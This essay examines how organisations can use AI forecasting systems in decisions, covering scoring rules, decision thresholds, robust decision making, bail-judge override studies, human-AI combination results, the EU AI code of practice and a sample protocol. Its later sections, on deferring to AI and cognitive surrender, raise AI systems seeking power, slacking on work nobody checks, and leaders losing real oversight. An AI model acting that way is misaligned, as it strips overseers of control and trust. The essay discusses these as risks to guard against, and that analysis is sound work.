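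The choice of score can affect training as well as testing. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model with different scores as the reward and tested them on 965 questions. The copy trained on the logarithmic score had a slightly worse Brier score than the Brier-trained copy (0.1653 against 0.1648) but a smaller calibration error (0.043 against 0.057). The team treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when calculating rewards, so training did not reward the models for distinguishing a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-100,000 chance. This floor is a concern for the release example because it is close to the 0.4% threshold. The results also provide little evidence about rare disasters, because more than a quarter of the events in the test happened.

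Someone who roughly knows their threshold can score the decisions directly. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares two tests for whether a cancer has spread, which it has in 20 of every 100 patients.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms | Brier score | Total harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious about raising the alarm | 10 | 4 | 0.14 | 194 |
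| Quick to raise the alarm | 1 | 40 | 0.41 | 59 |

The first test has a much better Brier score. But if doctors would treat anyone with at least a 5% risk, that implies a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The last column weights the harms this way, and on that measure the second test is far better. For people who can't name an exact threshold, Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the losses over only the range they find plausible. A company could do this for thresholds between 0.1% and 2%, though it would still need enough rare events to score.

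### When accuracy hardly matters

A better forecast is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose a company could require a second employee to approve every transfer of its model weights. The rule would cost 1, a theft would cost 2,000, and the rule would prevent a quarter of thefts, so it is worth adopting if the chance of a theft this year is above 0.2%. If three forecasters put that chance at 2%, 8% and 30%, all three estimates are above the threshold, and the company should adopt the rule and spend its forecasting budget on something else.

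The same check applies to the two forecasts for a treaty between the US and China, 1% and 2.2%. At 1%, the $10 million campaign that multiplies the odds by 1.1 is worth funding only if the funder values a treaty at about $10 billion or more. At 2.2%, that threshold falls to about $4.7 billion. The disagreement between the systems therefore affects the decision only for a funder whose valuation is between $4.7 billion and $10 billion.

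### Waiting for information

In the release example, the company had only two options, but it could also learn more before choosing. Suppose the 0.2% forecast is an average of two possibilities. There is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden dangerous ability, in which case the risk of disaster is 2%, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. A month of testing would show which is true, but the delay would mean a loss of 0.1.

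Releasing now has an expected loss of 1, and the full delay has an expected loss of 1.5. If the company tests first, it pays 0.1 for the month. Nine times out of ten it then releases a harmless model. Otherwise it goes on to the full delay, which costs 1 and leaves an expected loss of 5 from the remaining risk. The total is

0.1 + 10% × (1 + 5) = 0.7.

Testing is therefore the best option, even though the forecast is below the threshold for the full delay. The test result is worth up to 0.4, the most the company could give up for it and still do no worse than by releasing now. That value falls to 0.2 if the test would miss the dangerous ability half the time, and to zero if no result could change the company's plans.

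The answer also depends on whether the company can reverse the release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can release it now, test it during the first month and withdraw it if the test finds the ability. If a tenth of the risk falls in that month, the expected loss is 0.65, slightly less than from waiting. With these numbers, releasing first is better only if less than a fifth of the risk falls in the first month. A company that publishes the weights can't take them back, so testing after release leaves the expected loss at 1.

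Waiting can also be the irreversible choice. A company that delays an 18-month security project can't recover the lost months if a forecast worsens.

### Choosing without trusted probabilities

If a disaster would be a million times as bad as the delay, and delay still halves the risk, the threshold for delaying is a risk of 0.0002%. No track record could show whether a risk is above or below that. Some analysts would stop asking for a probability in such cases.

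*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, an alternative from the research institute RAND. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and find the conditions in which it fails. They look for an option that does tolerably well in most of those futures, rather than the best option for the most likely one. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions.

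To see how this works, add a third option to the original release example. The company could release the model in stages, starting with a few trusted customers, which costs 0.3 and removes 45% of the risk. These are the expected losses in three scenarios:

| Chance of disaster | Release now | Staged release | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.05 |
| 0.5% | 2.50 | 1.68 | 2.25 |
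| 5% | 25.00 | 14.05 | 13.50 |

The staged release is at most 0.55 worse than the best option, while the delay can be 0.95 worse and releasing now 11.5 worse. A company with no idea which row it is in has good reason to choose the staged release.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King defend this way of choosing in their book *Radical Uncertainty*. According to NYU Stern's summary, also titled *Radical Uncertainty*, they want people to adopt strategies that hold up in different futures "instead of inventing numbers to fill the gaps in our knowledge". In *Radical uncertainty*, Kay (2016) rejects Milton Friedman's view that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, and blames this kind of thinking for the risk models that banks used.

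The classic reply is that every choice implies probabilities. Someone whose choices don't fit any consistent set of probabilities will accept a series of bets that together are certain to lose money. A defence of the book, published by the European finance research network SUERF (2023), answers that rational people say "I don't know" about most things and don't bet on them.

That answer works for horse races, but the company with a finished model can't decline to bet, because holding the model back is a choice that also brings losses. Its choice also implies a range for the chance of disaster, averaged over the scenarios. With the losses above, the staged release has the lowest expected loss if that chance is between 0.13% and 2.8%. Below that range the company should release now, and above it the company should delay. Picking the scenarios also involves a judgement about probability. Without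 the 5% row, releasing now would never be more than 0.83 worse than the best option and would look safer than the delay.

UnHerd's *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020), a critical review, argues for keeping the models but giving them wide error bars and room for the unexpected. This seems better for most decisions about AI. Kay and King are right that nobody should treat a 0.2% forecast of disaster as a measurement. But the company can still ask whether the risk is plausibly between 0.13% and 2.8%, which is much easier to answer than whether it is 0.2% or 1%. If even that is too hard, comparing the worst results in the table is a reasonable fallback, provided someone who disagrees with the company helps choose the rows.

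### Who sets the costs

The threshold depends on C and L, and a forecaster can estimate only the factual parts of each: how long a delay would last, how much revenue it would cost and how many people a disaster would hurt. C and L also depend on value judgments about how much revenue is worth giving up to spare one person from harm and how to weigh people alive now against future generations.

People reveal such judgements whenever they choose a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a company that releases a model at a 1% risk of disaster, when a delay would halve that risk, is treating the disaster as at most 200 times as bad as the delay. Its directors may never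 have stated this ratio, and some might disagree with it.

The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. In a disaster where society loses 500, the company might lose only 50, because most of the victims would be other people. The company's threshold is then 4%, compared with 0.4% for society. At a 1% risk, the company would release the model and the public would want it held back, even though both accept the same forecast. More accurate forecasting would not resolve this disagreement, but a law that made the company pay for the damage might. A delay would also harm the public, for example by slowing medical research that the model could have helped, so a regulator has to estimate its own C instead of using the company's.

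A language model will readily suggest values for C and L, and if a user asks it only whether to release the model, its answer will depend on values it doesn't state. It is better to divide the work as the Denver researchers did in the dispute over police bullets, with forecasters estimating p and r and the people accountable for the decision setting the value of what is at stake. The people accountable should write down their figures before they see the forecast, because someone who already knows that the forecast is 1% and wants to release the model can settle on a loss of 150 instead of 500, which raises the threshold to 1.3%.

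## How much authority to give the forecast

Once an organisation agrees how harmful each mistake would be, it has a threshold, but somebody still has to act when a forecast crosses it. The forecast might appear alongside five other opinions in a briefing paper, or it might be enough to start a security project without another meeting. It is better to agree on both the harms and the forecast's role before the forecast arrives.

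### Four levels

| Level | What the forecast does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Is one input among several | A funder reads a 1% forecast for a US–China treaty alongside a diplomat's 10% |
| Default | Stands unless someone overrides it with written reasons | A funder ranks 400 small grant applications by their forecast chance of success |
| Trigger | Starts an agreed action when it crosses a line | A company starts protecting its model weights once the chance of a dangerous capability within 18 months reaches 20% |
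| Delegation | Settles each case without human review | A funder lets the system award $2,000 computing grants to students |

Using a forecast as advice requires the least evidence that the system is reliable, because people can ignore advice. A system that gives consistent answers, cites real sources and predicts more accurately than the base rate on similar questions is probably worth reading.

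Making the forecast the default requires evidence that the system forecasts the relevant kind of question at least as well as the staff who would otherwise decide. A published score can't show this because it doesn't compare the system with those staff, so they have to forecast the same questions. A funder could spend a year collecting both sets of probabilities, with staff writing theirs down before they see the system's.

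A trigger needs forecasts that are accurate near the threshold and don't cross it by chance. Suppose a system's typical forecast for the dangerous capability is 15%, and single runs vary with the eight-point standard deviation that Liptay and colleagues measured on difficult questions. About 27% of single runs would then reach the 20% threshold. Averaging ten runs cuts this to about 2%, but if weekly errors were unrelated, a company that checked every week would still have a 72% chance of at least one false start in a year. Acting only when the average reaches the threshold two weeks in a row lowers that chance to about 3%, and a week's delay matters little for an 18-month project.

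Delegating a type of decision to a forecaster requires hundreds of scored outcomes, quick feedback and small losses from any one mistake. Decisions about student computing grants could meet these conditions, but decisions to release a model can't, because they come up only a few times a year and one mistake could cause enormous losses.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Much of the best evidence on overriding algorithms comes from US bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large city who saw an algorithm's risk score and recommendation. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

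A lenient judge releases more people, so more of them miss court or get arrested again, even if the judge predicts well. The team therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the team compared the results with those of releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored as least risky. Some of that 80% had been detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released, so the team estimated this from other judges' cases, which the court had assigned more or less at random.

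About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of them would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, but seem to have made better use of facts it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The better judges' overrides resemble the broken-leg case, in which a specific fact justifies ignoring the formula.

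The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated news. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for the next defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points. A grant officer who marks down every application in the week after an AI accident would make a similar mistake.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with results less favourable to the algorithm. The trial compared cases in which the judge did and did not receive the algorithm's recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and about 75% after seeing it, but errors did not fall. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, mainly because it would have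 imposed cash bail on too many people who would have caused no trouble.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked people by risk. The Dane County recommendations also depended on a cutoff between release and bail, which was harsher than the judge's. A system can rank cases well and still give bad recommendations if its cutoff is in the wrong place. A language-model forecaster asked whether to release an AI model would also have to choose a cutoff, which is another reason to ask it only for the probability.

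People can also abandon an algorithm too quickly. The psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Letting decision-makers make small changes to a forecast may therefore be an easy way to prevent large ones.

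Automated advice sometimes has little effect on decisions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on courts and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### People and models together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

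When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination of the two beat either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one experiment, an AI system spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people helped by the AI with 69%. In the same set-up with photographs of birds, the AI again got 73%, but people got 81% and the combination got 90%. The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

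Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though the second figure rests on fewer than a tenth of the comparisons. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

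Ranking business ventures is closer to what an AI funder does. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had people and models rank 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much they would raise. Each model compared every pair twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that had a 0.74 correlation with the actual one. The correlations for three investors with MBAs were between 0.04 and 0.45, and the correlation for the combined ranking of 346 managers was 0.19.

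Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this an augmentation trap, in which a human check on a better forecaster mostly adds errors.

A funder should expect somewhat less than 0.74, because the team knew which model was best only after the results came in. When the models ranked a second set of 26 projects, the order of the models from best to worst had a correlation of only about 0.54 with their order on the first set, so a funder choosing in advance could easily have picked a weaker one. The managers ranked the projects poorly overall, but their five favourites raised 85% as much money as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's five. A funder whose results depend on a few outstanding projects might therefore prefer the managers.

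Nobody in that tournament discussed the projects with a model. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a small pilot in which people worked with models on questions from Polymarket.

| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly copied the model | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
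| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone (average) | 4 | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

People who used the model to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question, apparently because they used it to confirm what they already thought. The nine best did about as well as the market. But Ming sorted people by how they used the model only afterwards, the groups were tiny, and anyone who looked up the market price would have scored about as well as the best nine. The pilot suggests that how people use a model matters, but it doesn't show that people can learn to use one well.

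There is also a statistical reason why combining forecasts is hard. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person who is unsure how good a model is can be certain of gaining from it. In their simplest case, a rule that guarantees an improvement exists only if

γ < δ(1 − r²).

Here r is the correlation between the person's forecasts and the outcomes, δ is the lowest possible covariance between the model's forecasts and the outcomes, and γ is the highest possible covariance between the model's errors and the person's. If δ is 0.3, γ can be as high as 0.225 for a mediocre forecaster with r = 0.5, but only 0.057 for an excellent one with r = 0.9. Byun and Wilder compared real forecasts and found that people's errors and models' errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to look for what others might have missed reduced this correlation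 but did not reliably remove it.

That condition is for a guaranteed gain, and a person may still gain without the guarantee. Someone who knows how accurate the model is can benefit from almost any new information it adds, so tracking its accuracy is worthwhile.

### How far this carries over to AI strategy

Bail judges see thousands of similar defendants and could learn within months how each release turned out. Kickstarter projects come with standard descriptions and finish raising money in weeks. Csaszar and colleagues warn that their result may not hold over longer periods, with richer information, or where the outcome depends on what the evaluator does next. All three conditions apply when a company is deciding how to respond to a rival.

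The more general finding, that people improve on AI forecasts where they are the better forecasters, probably applies here too, but it is hard to know who is better. The best systems are about as accurate as top professionals at predicting whether a bill will leave committee this year. Most policy staff are not top professionals, so frequent overrides would probably do harm. Neither the systems nor the staff have a track record on questions such as whether a treaty will exist in 2040, and Alexander says researchers still need to learn how quickly the systems' accuracy declines on less traditional questions. An organisation can therefore reasonably give forecasts different levels of authority for different questions.

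### Accepting the forecast too easily

A recommendation can also change decisions by protecting people from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Among borderline defendants, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. One explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation expect less blame if the defendant later commits a crime.

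*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then went back to normal. Misconduct barely changed. This also suggests that people follow recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame. An executive who releases a model because "the forecast was 0.2%" would have the same kind of protection, so a company should require written reasons for following a forecast in a major decision, as well as for overriding one.

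In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) describes "cognitive surrender", in which people hand tiring and uncertain thinking over to a model. Mazarr imagines rival governments whose AI advisers exchange dozens of moves a day, while leaders hesitate to step in because they can't follow what is happening. The evidence comes from informal exercises with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, so this is a warning about what could happen.

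A person can also keep the final say in name only. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. One reader added that a president who makes every decision but gets every briefing from an AI system has handed over much the same power.

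A manager can fairly easily check whether staff are reading the rationales behind the forecasts they accept. If staff have accepted 200 forecasts in a row, either the system is excellent or they aren't reading the rationales. The manager can find out by occasionally inserting a forecast with an obvious mistake, such as the wrong deadline, and seeing whether anyone objects.

### Forecasts in rules and company frameworks

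The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, already gives forecasts a formal role. Its chapter on the most capable models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has signatories divide serious risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on forecasts made with other companies, but they have to explain their assumptions. They can also use forecasts of general trends, such as growth in computing power, as evidence when assessing a risk.

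Under the code, these forecasts are advice. Companies use them to decide when to prepare, but the assessed risk of an actual model determines which safeguards it needs. If a forecast put the arrival of a dangerous model two years too late, the error would not breach any threshold, but the company might have the model with no safeguards ready.

The code does not require the forecasts to come from a language model, but it states that signatories will often need methods that are at least state of the art. Regulators might therefore one day ask why a company relied on an informal guess when better forecasters were available.

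CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce has discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry view. Averaging the estimates would reduce random errors, but not errors the companies share. Every signatory has some reason to prefer a later date, since an earlier one would mean paying for safeguards sooner. An outside forecast on the same question would be a useful comparison.

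The code's forecasting duties are also new. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance. The *safety security framework*, which refers to the code, has separate headings for forecasting methods and current forecasts. This separation is sensible because it lets an outsider compare this year's dates with last year's and see whether the method has changed.

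### The case for deferring more

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that avoiding deference will become harder as AI improves, because a company that insists on human judgement for every decision will fall behind one that doesn't, and people will eventually struggle to supervise systems much more capable than they are. By deference, Greenblatt means letting AI systems make the strategic decisions, manage the risks and do nearly all the work of building their successors, which goes far beyond accepting a probability from a forecaster.

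Greenblatt sets three conditions for this to go well. The AI must be wise and competent even on open-ended work that nobody can easily check, such as choosing a company's safety strategy. It must really be trying to do what people want on such work, and it must not seek power for itself. Greenblatt suspects the first two may be the bigger obstacles in practice.

A forecasting record helps only partly in deciding how much authority to give a system. Accurate answers about elections are some evidence of competence, but little evidence of whether the system would put as much effort into work that nobody can check, and almost no evidence of whether it would seek power.

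Greenblatt thinks that deferring to AI systems in a hurry would carry huge risks, and that buying more time for safety work would be much better. If a hurried handover is unavoidable, Greenblatt would defer to systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed, because more capable ones are harder to oversee. People could also defer task by task, for instance by letting AI systems do safety research while people still choose the strategy. Even under full deference, people would keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

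*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes between trusting AI systems that could do serious harm if they chose to and letting those systems make decisions. It predicts that companies will do the first too early and the second too late. For example, a company might let AI systems run its data centres while a committee slowly approves decisions that the systems would make better. Critics of the draft reply that the distinction is hard to draw, since shareholders also depend on employees who could wreck the company, and nobody calls that a handover. They would rather ask how much oversight remains, and whether one AI system holds the power or many share it and check each other.

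One argument for keeping people in charge is accountability. Voters can remove a legislator who ignored a 30% chance of disaster, and a court can question a company's directors. Replacing an automated forecaster after a bad decision punishes nobody and may not show what went wrong. This argument holds even if the system forecasts better than people do, but it is weaker when people have little real chance to disagree with the forecast.

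Harford makes a different argument, that forecasting teaches the people who do it. He compares automating a forecast to having a language model write an essay, where the text may be excellent but the person who typed the prompt has not done the thinking. A planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to work through possibilities they would otherwise avoid. Tetlock and two colleagues also found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

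If staff lose their forecasting skills, it would matter most when the system fails. People who haven't made a forecast in three years would find it hard to spot a bad one, and even harder to take over. They could stay in practice by forecasting a few questions a month, which would take little time.

### Why forecasting units get closed

A forecasting operation can also have too little authority to last. Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, set one up and later disbanded it. Michael Story, who spent time there, recalls Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, saying that some of the most useful material in the pandemic was plain explanation of what was going on, rather than forecasts. The explanation helped people think about their options. A minister who hears that there is a 60% chance of 50,000 cases a day still needs to know how the virus spreads and what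 would slow it down.

People who advise governments and companies offer several reasons why forecasting efforts rarely last. Keeping score threatens senior people's reputations. A good average record means little to someone making a single enormous decision. Forecasters estimate whether something will happen, but the decision-maker wants to know what to do about it. The problem is also often secret, so no public question covers it. It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most in Downing Street.

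Cheaper forecasts solve none of these problems, although a language-model forecaster can at least answer confidential questions and explain its answers at length. A unit would have a better chance of solving them if it tied every forecast it commissioned to a decision, a date and a named person who had agreed beforehand to use the forecast.

### A written protocol

An organisation can put all of this on one page, as in this example for a funder that uses forecasts as a default for small AI safety grants.

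| Part | What the funder writes down |
| --- | --- |
| Level | Default for grants up to $50,000 with a milestone within 18 months, and advice for anything larger |
| Override rule | Staff record their own probability before seeing the system's. They can move the forecast by up to five points freely. A larger change needs a specific fact, its source and a second signature |
| Log | The question, date, system version, both probabilities, final decision, reasons and the name of whoever decided |
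| Scoring | Every six months, staff compare both sets of probabilities with the known outcomes |
| Suspension | Any event on an agreed list turns the forecast back into advice until a named person restores it |

Scoring should use the probabilities as well as the decisions. Suppose the system gives a project a 30% chance of success and a grant officer overrides this with 60%. If the project succeeds, the squared error is 0.49 for the system and 0.16 for the officer, so the override reduces the error by 0.33. If the project fails, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.36, so the override increases the error by 0.27. The override improves the expected score if the true chance is above 45%, halfway between the two forecasts.

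Luck has a large effect on these scores. Even if the officer's 60% is exactly right every time, the funder would need about 80 overrides like this one for an 80% chance of a statistically significant gain. Few officers will make that many in a year, so it makes sense to pool officers' overrides by the kind of reason given. Having seen unpublished results may turn out to be a good reason to override the forecast, and being impressed by the founder a bad one.

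The funder also never sees how rejected projects would have done, just as a court never sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Funding a random one in 20 of the narrowly rejected applications would provide some outcomes to score the forecasts against.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) warns that a source's past competence doesn't guarantee that it will stay reliable. The funder might therefore suspend the default when any of these things happens:

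- The vendor changes the underlying model, and nobody has tested the new version.
- One of the warning signs of a broken pattern appears, such as a long run of misses in the same direction.
- Someone finds planted evidence among the system's sources.
- The grant concerns the company that made the model, or would pay for oversight of AI systems like it.
- Staff forecasts have clearly beaten the system's at the last two reviews.

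A company that uses a trigger needs the same five parts, but its override rule should make the weight-protection project easier to start than to cancel. Any senior security officer should be able to start the project early, because they may know about an attempted theft that isn't in the system's data. Cancelling it after the forecast has crossed the threshold should require a board vote, since the company can't recover lost months. Suspending the trigger should not cancel the project, and the company should decide in advance who will watch for the danger while the trigger is off.

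Both organisations should run one round a year without the system, to find out whether their staff can still do the work.
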